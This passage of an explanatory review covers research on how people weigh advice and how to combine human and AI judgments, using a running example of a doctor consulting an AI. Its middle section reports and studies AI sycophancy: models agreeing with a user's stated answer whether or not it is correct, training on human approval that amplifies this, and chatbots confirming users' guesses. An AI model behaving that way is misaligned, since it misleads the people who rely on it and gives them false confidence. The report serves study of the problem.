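In the anonymous version, writing on the pad cut conformity by about a third, and writing on a sheet, signed or unsigned, cut it by about three quarters. Signing the sheet made no difference in that version, and in the face-to-face version the students who signed conformed somewhat more than those who did not. Deutsch and Gerard had expected a public commitment to bind people more tightly than a private one. They guessed that students felt others could see anything written in permanent form, even on an unsigned sheet, so only the pad was private. The pad may have reduced conformity by keeping students from misremembering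 their first impression, or by making their answer less tentative. Each condition had only 11 to 13 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Deutsch and Gerard saw commitment as a way to support independent thinking. But the majority in their experiment was wrong whenever it contradicted what a student could plainly see, so every refusal to change an answer counted as a success. A student who keeps a wrong answer against a correct majority behaves the same way.

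Suppose a person and an advisor disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and judging first cuts the share on which the person switches to the advisor's answer from 60% to 20%, regardless of who is right. If the advisor is right on 20 of the questions, judging first raises the person's correct answers from 44 to 68. If the advisor is right on 80, it lowers them from 56 to 32, a loss equal to the gain in the first case.

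Commitment can therefore improve accuracy with a good advisor only if it also makes people better at telling when to switch. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment could not show this, because the majority never corrected a student's mistake. Yaniv's students, who all judged first, could tell to some extent. When the made-up advice was far from their own answer, the more knowledgeable half gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. Even when the advice was helpful, then, they moved only about a quarter of the way towards it.

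### Choosing between candidates

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested only numerical estimates, and they cite research on choosing job applicants as evidence that a first opinion also interferes with choices. That research, *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), used a puzzle known as a hidden profile. Each member of a group starts with information that favours the wrong candidate, and only the group's combined information reveals the best one. Groups usually fail to identify that candidate. The common explanations are that, during discussion, members don't share enough of what only they know or agree too early.

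Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt replaced the live group discussion with a transcript. Participants read their own part of the information and then the transcript, in which all the facts came out. If the initial information was misleading, most participants still failed to find the best candidate. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) had participants state a preference before reading a discussion transcript and later rate the importance and credibility of each fact. Participants gave higher ratings to facts that supported their first preference, which helps explain why they stuck with it.

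Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, saw two problems with this evidence. The people in the transcript confirmed the misleading facts whenever they shared them, which may have made those facts more convincing. The conversational format may also have made the candidates harder to compare.

Their second experiment therefore used plain lists of facts about three candidates for a professorship. One group read a single list, stated a preference and then received two more lists. Another group received all three lists at once before choosing. Everyone had the same facts when they made their final choice. Among those who had stated a preference earlier, 25% chose the best candidate, compared with 78% of those who had not.

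This strongly supports the critics, although the groups had only 16 and 18 people. The participants did not have to trust an advisor's judgment, since they could read the facts for themselves. But the researchers had designed the first list to mislead, and 94% of the people who stated a preference began with the same wrong candidate. A doctor who judges first may well have seen everything the AI has, and her first answer will often be right. In an earlier experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, sticking with a first preference helped participants whose initial information favoured the best candidate, and 76% of them chose that candidate in the end.

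In their own experiment, Rothmund and colleagues found that the 120 students showed more of the bias in how they treated new information when they believed that most of their group shared their preference. They were also less likely to find the better candidate in that case. The bias was weaker when students thought the task had a demonstrably correct answer, but only if they had heard nothing about the others' preferences.

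### Why people discount advice

Whether a different procedure could prevent this waste depends on why people discount advice. Yaniv proposes that they do so because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. The doctor remembers the cough and the other patients she saw that week, while the AI may give her only a one-word diagnosis. If she weighs each opinion by the support she can find for it, she will favour her own, even if she is neither vain nor stubborn.

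This would explain why people who know more discount advice more, since they can recall more evidence for their own view. It would also explain why advice close to a person's own view gets more weight than distant advice, because the person's own reasons partly support it. Faulmüller and colleagues describe a related process in which people examine information more thoroughly when it contradicts what they believe, so they find more faults in it, even if they have no wish to distort it. If Yaniv is right, people should discount an advisor less when it gives convincing reasons for its answer.

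Another explanation is that people think they are better judges than others, much as they tend to think they are better drivers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that some data fit this, but object that it does not explain why people give good advice more weight than bad, or why they discount advice less when they know less. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, with identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. If people discounted advice only because they misjudged who was more accurate, the feedback should have helped them correct this, although a belief in one's superiority may persist despite feedback.

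Anchoring could also produce discounting, if people start from their own estimate and adjust too little. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reject this account because the students in Studies 2 and 3 recorded no estimate of their own to act as an anchor. They add that the main theories of anchoring deal with a single starting number, while their students saw five or six. Their first objection is not very strong, because a student who reads "orange" may think "100" without typing it, and that silent estimate could also be an anchor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel themselves believe that people form such estimates.

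People may also discount advice to stay consistent with what they have already said. This explanation matters most to anyone who plans to make people record an answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel agree that the motive can be powerful when an opinion is public or changing it threatens a person's self-image. But the students they studied worked alone at a computer on neutral questions and earned money for accurate answers. A wish for consistency also doesn't readily explain why people are sensitive to the quality of advice and the limits of their own knowledge, and it doesn't explain why most of the blindfolded students in Study 3 changed their answer once they learned the name of the food.

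The point about Study 3 is weaker than it seems, because a student who has guessed the calories in "D" has little to defend when she learns that D is an orange. The Magic Pad is also a reason for caution, because students who wrote an answer that nobody else would see still conformed less than students who wrote nothing, though better memory of the first impression could explain this. Yaniv and Milyavsky concede that they cannot rule out some effect of commitment even in private. Unequal access to reasons seems to explain the most findings, but a wish for consistency may well add to the discounting.

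### When people cannot suspend judgment

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that blindfolding may be hard to use outside the laboratory. A doctor has to know the symptoms to treat the patient, and she usually learns them before she consults an AI. Their real-world example is a panel of physicians that drew up guidelines on when to perform gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator gave no opinion and combined the members' judgments with an averaging formula. The administrator didn't need to form an opinion because the physicians had already given theirs, but a doctor alone with a patient has to judge for herself.

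The advantage of the blindfold also depended on having several advisors. With only one, a blindfolded student could do little but repeat the advisor's number, and a single estimate from the pool missed by 91.2 calories. A student who averaged that number with an equally good estimate of her own could expect to miss by about 74. Even if she gave her own estimate too much weight, she would normally be more accurate than if she had repeated the advice.

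An AI system is usually a single advisor, but it may be far more accurate than the person it advises. The advisors in the calorie studies were other students, who were no better on average than the people they advised. When the advisor is much better, someone without an opinion loses little accuracy by adopting the advice, but someone who sticks to a poor first answer ends up much less accurate than they could have been.

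Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that a person who knows more than her advisors is right to favour her own opinion, so suspending judgment matters less for her. They are more concerned about groups whose members know about the same amount and can't easily tell who is the better judge, such as panels of doctors or committees of economic advisors.

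## The case that an AI shown the first answer will hand it back

The doctor who has written "influenza" in her notes can give the AI only the patient's symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or she can add that she thinks it is influenza and ask whether the AI agrees. If she adds her own diagnosis and the AI tends to side with its users, it may answer "influenza" for a patient whose symptoms alone would have led it to dengue. Even if she was willing to change her mind, this answer gives her no reason to. She mistakes the agreement for a second opinion and treats the patient for influenza with more confidence than before.

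Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, whether or not it is correct. Judging first could make this problem worse because it gives people an answer to reveal to the model. The argument assumes that people include their answers in their questions, that models lean towards the answers they are shown, and that people then mistake the agreement for independent support.

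### How the first answer gets into the question

People who ask for advice about a quantity often include their own number. Reif and colleagues (2024) found that between 20 and 50% of such requests included the seeker's own thinking, depending on the sample. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the paper, gives the example of someone who asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" According to Gaskell, in *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice*, the researchers also read more than 800 posts on a personal finance forum, and 30 to 40% of them contained the writer's own view. For example, some people asked whether four credit cards were too many rather than how many to have.

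The paper's five preregistered experiments, with 6,981 participants, tested why people reveal their own view when asking for advice. They did so more often when they wanted to seem capable or hard-working, and less often when they were trying not to influence the advisor. Revealing their view made a better impression but made the advice less useful. In one study, Gaskell reports, participants estimated the height of a building with help from six advisors. Those who included their own guess in the request were less accurate, because the six replies were too similar.

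In two preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, Reif and colleagues (2025) found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to reveal their view. Someone who follows the usual recommendation to work out an answer first may therefore be more likely to reveal that answer when asking for advice.

The advisors in this research were human. People may well care less about looking competent to a chatbot, but the 2025 explanation should still apply, because an answer someone has just worked out comes to mind easily whoever the advisor is.

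Chatbot users appear to do something similar in real conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined leading questions in a dataset of health conversations with chatbots. A leading question names a treatment and asks whether it will work, while a neutral one asks for the best treatment. About 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading, and about 33% of conversations with a treatment question included a leading one. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions, and both judged 18 of them (24%) to be about an inappropriate treatment. These figures only roughly indicate how often users state an answer, because some of the conversations were already years old and someone who names a drug may only have read about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes other users who phrase their questions neutrally to hide their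 preference.

### Why a model leans towards the user's answer

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly with that model. If people tend to pick responses that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

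Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. When the team used the preference model behind the AI assistant Claude 2 to select responses or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

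A small preference for agreement can still matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that the model would endorse it with probability p before this training. When the training is light, with strength β, the probability changes by approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

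The model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses get a higher average reward than corrections. The size of the change depends on how unsure the model was. If β times the difference in reward is 0.2, a model that was evenly split becomes 5 percentage points more likely to agree, while a model that would have agreed only 2% of the time becomes 0.4 points more likely. The doctor has most reason to consult an AI on difficult cases, and the model is also more likely to be unsure about those.

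Newer evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than many assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that set, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two sets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. People often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim. The sets differed sharply on invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The pressure on a model to agree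 therefore depends heavily on whose preferences its developer uses. Automated grading can add to that pressure. When the team trained a small model with an AI grader that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with a grader that played those values down.

Seeking approval may not be the whole explanation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models questions they could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the claim even when it came from someone other than the user, and more often when the source seemed reliable. The user's false belief also swayed them about as much when they were told only a private grader would see the response. On this account, models treat whatever appears in the prompt as evidence and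 give the user's unsupported opinion too much weight. The doctor gets her own diagnosis back under either explanation, but this one would make the problem harder to fix, because the same habit lets a model learn from good information.

### What agreement is worth when the model gives way

An example with made-up numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the doctor is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. She shows the AI her answer each time, and it gives her answer in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, regardless of who is right.

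| Out of 100 questions | AI judges independently | AI gives way in half of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66 | 83 |
| They agree and are right | 63 | 66.5 |
| They agree and are wrong | 3 | 16.5 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 95% | 80% |

When they agree, she is wrong about one time in 20 if the AI judges independently and one time in five if it gives way. Of the 30 answers she initially gets wrong, an independent AI would agree with 3, or 10%, while an AI that gives way would agree with 16.5, or 55%.

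The AI still disagrees with her on 17 questions and is right on 13.5 of them, about 79%, the same rate as before. If she switches every time it disagrees, she gets 80 answers right, compared with 90 if it had never seen her answers. She can't find this loss by examining the disagreements, because the missing corrections are all on questions where the AI agreed with her.

### When the advice already contains the first estimate

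With numbers, a model can give way partially. Suppose that its advice is a blend, with a share d taken from the person's own estimate:

advice = d × first estimate + (1 − d) × the model's independent estimate

The advice then lies only 1 − d of the way from her estimate to the one the model would have given alone. If she moves a share w of the way to the advice, she moves w × (1 − d) of the way to that independent estimate.

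Suppose a person estimates 100, and a model would have answered 200 without seeing her number. With d = 0.6, it answers 140 after seeing it, and she settles on 120, halfway between the two. The standard formula gives a weight of advice of 20 / 40, or 0.5, which looks like a fair compromise between two opinions. But she has moved only 20 of the 100 units between her first estimate and the model's independent one, so the information she lacked has a weight of 0.2.

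Researchers cannot detect this from the weight of advice, because the formula contains only the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. To find d, they would have to ask the model the same question without the person's answer. The measured weight might even rise as the model bends further, because blended advice lies closer to the person's own estimate and people often give more weight to opinions close to their own. People can give advice a normal weight and gain almost no accuracy, as in Yaniv's third study, where the computer built its advice from each student's own answer.

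Blending sacrifices much of the gain in accuracy when the model is more accurate than the person. If the person's error spread is 10 and the model's is 5, moving halfway to the model's independent estimate leaves her with a spread of 5.6, but moving halfway to the blend leaves her with 8.1. Even adopting the blend outright would leave a spread of 6.3, because 60% of the blend is her own estimate.

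### Confidence from opinions that are not independent

People could protect themselves by trusting agreement less when the advisor had seen their answer, but experiments on human advice suggest they don't do this well. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. According to passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, each participant saw three estimates from a pool of 100. On half of the trials, participants read in a heading that the computer had drawn the three at random. On the other half, they read that the three were the ones closest to their own first estimate.

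Three opinions selected because they agree with someone are poor evidence that she is right. But the participants became more confident after seeing them, and not after seeing the random ones. When they could bet on their final answers, they did so on 58% of the trials with selected opinions and 42% of those with random ones. Yet they were less accurate with the selected opinions. In a 2008 conference abstract, the same researchers report that people judged more accurately with the independent opinions. They suggest that people pay attention to how consistent a set of opinions is and neglect how it came about. The four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* fit this explanation, because participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether or not its sources were independent.

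These participants could read about the selection in a heading on the screen, but a chatbot's user usually has no such notice. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with sycophantic chatbots, said that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Someone who believes this will take even not being corrected as support.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a perfectly logical person would make the same mistake if she didn't know that the AI was choosing evidence to fit her view. Imagine 100 doctors who each think a patient equally likely to have influenza or dengue. Half of them name one disease and half the other. An AI then shows each doctor a detail from the patient's record. Details chosen at random would point to the true disease 80% of the time, but this AI chooses them so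 that they point to the doctor's stated diagnosis 80% of the time. A doctor who thinks her detail was chosen at random will raise her confidence in her diagnosis to 80% if it fits and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. On average she ends at 68%, up from 50%, whether her diagnosis is right or wrong. As the AI shows the doctors more details, they all approach certainty, though half of them are wrong.

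In general, if the people who hold each hypothesis are as numerous as the evidence so far warrants, the group's average belief in any hypothesis h after seeing such data d is

Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h)

which is exactly what it was beforehand. The group learns nothing, although its members grow more certain. Koehler and Beauregard's students saw agreement because the advice had shaped their own opinions. Here the person's opinion shapes the advice.

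Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by 2", but the rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then supplied another set of numbers, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

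| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one the researchers told to confirm people's guesses. Participants were about five times as likely to find the rule when the chatbot chose examples that had nothing to do with what they had said. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was mostly justified, since 70% of them were still wrong. The puzzle favours this result because people usually guess a rule narrower than the true one, so examples that fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. It is also an abstract game with little at stake.

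On personal matters, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar effect on confidence. In one of its studies, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

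Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less. Their 200 participants recorded an opinion on three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then discussed each with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to agree, some to put accuracy before agreement, and some had no special instructions. The type of chatbot did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, but the accuracy-first chatbot was more likely than the one without special instructions to leave people less confident. With about 50 people for each type, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The questions also have no correct answers, so there is no way to judge whether anyone's confidence was justified. Participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so users who choose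 the most pleasant chatbot may choose one that rarely corrects them.

### Forming an answer without showing it

Defenders of judging first can fairly reply that the danger comes from showing the AI the answer, not from forming one. The doctor can keep "influenza" in her notes and give the AI only the symptoms. The number puzzle supports this reply, because all of its participants formed a guess, and those who did best had a chatbot that ignored their guesses.

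People who want credit for having thought about a question can get it without revealing their answer. Roberto (2025), in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*, describes what Reif, Larrick and Soll call a preparation signal. The person says she has already made an estimate but would like to hear the advisor's before sharing it. In one of their studies, this seemed to make about as good an impression as revealing the estimate. Someone asking a chatbot can simply leave her answer out.

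This takes some care in practice, because a user can reveal her view through how she frames a question or through something she said earlier in the conversation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. If thinking first makes people more likely to reveal their view, an instruction to judge first may undo some of its own benefit. Software that records the doctor's answer where the model can't read it would be more reliable than counting on her to keep it to herself.

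An AI may also gain from what a competent person tells it. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence, so it is reasonable for an AI to move somewhat towards it. Suppose an AI gives "yes" a 60% chance of being right, and a doctor who is right 70% of the time says "no". If her judgment is independent of the AI's, the probability of "no" rises from 40% to about 61%, and the AI should switch. If the AI had been 90% sure of "yes", it should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 79%.

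Making models less responsive to users can also make them disregard correct suggestions. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 looks like a better advisor than Claude Sonnet 5 if judged only by how often each adopted the user's suggestion (21% of the time, compared with 78%). But when the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although the suggestion was correct on half of the questions.

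To learn from a user properly, a model would have to give more weight to people who know more. The models in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) barely did so, agreeing about as often with self-described beginners as with advanced users. The doctor also has to know how the model used her answer. If the error spreads are again 10 for her and 5 for the model, the best blend gives her estimate a weight of 0.2. If the model produces that blend and she adopts it, her final errors have a spread of 4.5. If she treats the blend as an independent opinion and averages it with her own estimate, she counts her estimate twice, and the spread rises to 6.3. That is worse than the 5.6 she would get by averaging her estimate with that of a model that had never seen it.

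## The case for keeping the two judgments apart and combining them by rule

The doctor still decides how much the AI's answer counts, whether she makes her diagnosis before or after seeing it. Some researchers would remove that decision by having the hospital collect the two judgments separately, without giving the doctor the AI's answer or the AI hers, and combine them by a rule chosen in advance. She then has no chance to dismiss the AI's answer because it differs from her own, and the AI can't simply repeat her answer back to her.

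For numerical estimates, the simplest rule is to average the two judgments, which beat both groups of students in the calorie studies. Labels such as "influenza" and "dengue" can't be averaged, so a rule for combining them has to settle disagreements another way.

### A second person breaks the tie

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. On yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when it could change the result.

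The people in this procedure have to be good at the task, but they don't have to be good at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues think that the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, depends on people telling right advice from wrong, and that people do this badly.

If everyone's errors are unrelated, the accuracy of the procedure follows from the accuracy H of each person and the accuracy M of the AI:

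accuracy = H × M + H × (1 − M) × H + (1 − H) × M × H

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. Two examples show how much the result depends on the relative accuracy of people and AI.

| Out of 100 questions | People right 80%, AI 80% | People right 70%, AI 90% |
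|---|---|---|
| First person and AI agree and are right | 64 | 63 |
| First person and AI agree and are wrong | 4 | 3 |
| They disagree | 32 | 34 |
| Second person settles the disagreement correctly | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Final answers that are right | 89.6 | 86.8 |

In the first example, the procedure is right about 90% of the time, well above the 80% that any of the three would reach alone. In the second, it is right about 87% of the time, far better than a person alone but worse than the AI. The two people together overrule the AI on 13 questions and are right on only 5.

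Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this requirement applies to any rule that accepts an answer whenever the person and the AI agree. Such a rule beats both of them only if it is right more than half the time when it sides with the person against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the person. If people are right 70% of the time, the tie-break procedure meets the first condition only if the AI's accuracy is below about 84%.

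### Ten sets of old data

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI advice, applied the rule, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

| Task | Gain over AI advice (percentage points) | Cases needing a second person |
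|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 4.7 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 3.3 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 0.3 | 30% |

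The procedure did better in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points when the team pooled the data, although several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be strong evidence. It was also more accurate than advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

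The hotel reviews also show why improving on what people achieve with AI advice is a modest standard. The AI there was right 87% of the time, while the procedure would be right about 70% of the time by the formula above. If accuracy were the only goal, a website should have used the AI alone.

The gain came from the cases where the first judgment and the AI's differed, about a third of the total. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person gave that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the procedure gained nearly 8 correct answers per 100 cases and lost about 4.

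The procedure protects poorly against bad AI advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people on their own. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

### Too little reliance and poor discrimination

People who are given advice could fall short because they use too little of it or because they can't tell which advice to use. To separate the two, Berger and colleagues borrowed a model from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice that contradicts their own answer, and the false alarm rate is how often they follow wrong advice that does. The model turns the two rates into two scores:

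discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. Discrimination is 0 for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means a tendency to reject advice. The average rates above, a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. People could distinguish right advice from wrong only slightly, and they tended to reject both.

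Which weakness does more harm depends on the AI. Suppose again that people and the AI are each right 80% of the time. A person with those average rates would finish with 82% of her answers right, compared with about 90% for the tie-break procedure. If she lost her reluctance to take advice but was no better at telling good advice from bad, she would reach only 83%, so poor discrimination accounts for nearly all of the gap. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, she would finish at 78%. Losing her reluctance would raise that to 83%, and accepting all the advice would raise it to 90%, above the procedure's 87%.

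The datasets show the same contrast. For the hotel reviews, people could have matched the procedure just by accepting more advice. For the book reviews, where people and the AI were both right more than 80% of the time, people would have needed to be much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The model correctly predicted which approach would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

These results don't settle whether people should judge first. In some of the datasets, people answered before they saw the advice and could then revise their answers, and in others they saw the advice along with the question. The results compare advice given in either way with a rule that combines the person's and the AI's judgments without any revision by the person.

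### Letting the AI's confidence decide

A rule can also take into account how confident the AI is. In the MIT working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how best to divide a fact-checking task between people and GPT-4o. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

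In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability in view. They were more accurate than the AI when that probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, but outside that range they would have done better to follow the AI. The team therefore designed a policy in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, and tested it against alternatives on a new group.

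| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

After the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This suggests that keeping the two judgments apart would lose almost nothing.

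Agarwal and colleagues then tested how much a designer would gain by collecting people's own probabilities and combining them with the AI's in a formula. The best formula they could fit reached 75.3%, against 74.9% for the policy that didn't collect them. So when an organisation can automate the easy cases, asking people for their assessments adds little. But participants gave their probabilities after seeing the AI's, so the formula combined the AI's probabilities with ones they had already influenced. Separate judgments might have added more. The researchers also warn that people may exaggerate their reports if they know a formula will process them.

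The researchers' explanation for why people underused the AI fits egocentric discounting. In a model of how participants combined their own information with the AI's, correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The researchers note that an earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so this pattern may be limited to amateurs.

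The better the AI, the less people can add under either rule. In an August 2026 revision, the team estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access in place of GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of labour, with people deciding about 14% of cases, would raise that to 86.7%. If people made every decision while seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

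### The second person's time and the first person's responsibility

The tie-break procedure needs a second person in 20 to 49% of cases, which adds expense for an organisation that now uses one person per decision but can save money for one that already uses several. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the procedure with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. Across six datasets, the tie-break procedure was between 2.3 and 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28 to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

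The procedure works better when the second person, who breaks ties, is more accurate. In *Beyond AI advice*, people from the least accurate third of a group did 17 points better with the procedure than with AI advice if the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, people at every level of accuracy did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

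An organisation that cares only about accuracy will often do best to let a more accurate AI decide alone. Berger and colleagues reply that law and public trust often require a human decision-maker, and that under their procedure at least one person has always chosen the final answer. That is true, but it gives people only a weak form of responsibility. The AI and a colleague may outvote the doctor who examined the patient, and she then has to treat him for a disease she doesn't believe he has. When she and the AI agree, nobody reviews the case again. Under the MIT policy, no person even sees the cases that the AI is confident about.

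### Errors that people and AI share

The 90% in the first example depends on errors being unrelated, but the reanalysis suggests that real errors are related, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. The second person was right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if the errors were unrelated.

Suppose that people and the AI are each right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the procedure's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. It would fall by the same amount if all the questions were equally hard but the AI saw the first person's answer and switched to it in half of the cases where the two would have disagreed.

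Shared errors can do more damage than this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules that turn several parties' probabilities into a yes or no, when each party's probabilities are accurate on average. It shows that any such rule can do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Suppose two people and an AI each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and every wrong answer is shared by exactly two of them. A majority vote then gets 45 questions wrong.

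Such a pattern is unlikely, but the theorem means that accuracy figures alone cannot guarantee a gain. Peng and colleagues find that combination works when the parties' errors are independent, or when there is data on who tends to be right when they disagree. There is some reason to expect independent errors. In five of the six datasets in the companion paper, people's decisions resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's, so an AI added more new information than another person would. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations on more than 2,100 written cases in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of either alone, especially on open-ended diagnoses.

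### Real tie-breakers in breast screening

The researchers simulated tie-breaking in the ten datasets by pairing people who had worked alone and using one of their existing answers as the deciding vote. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might take more care or become more cautious. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also warns that simulations on old data may underestimate how many disagreements people will have to settle.

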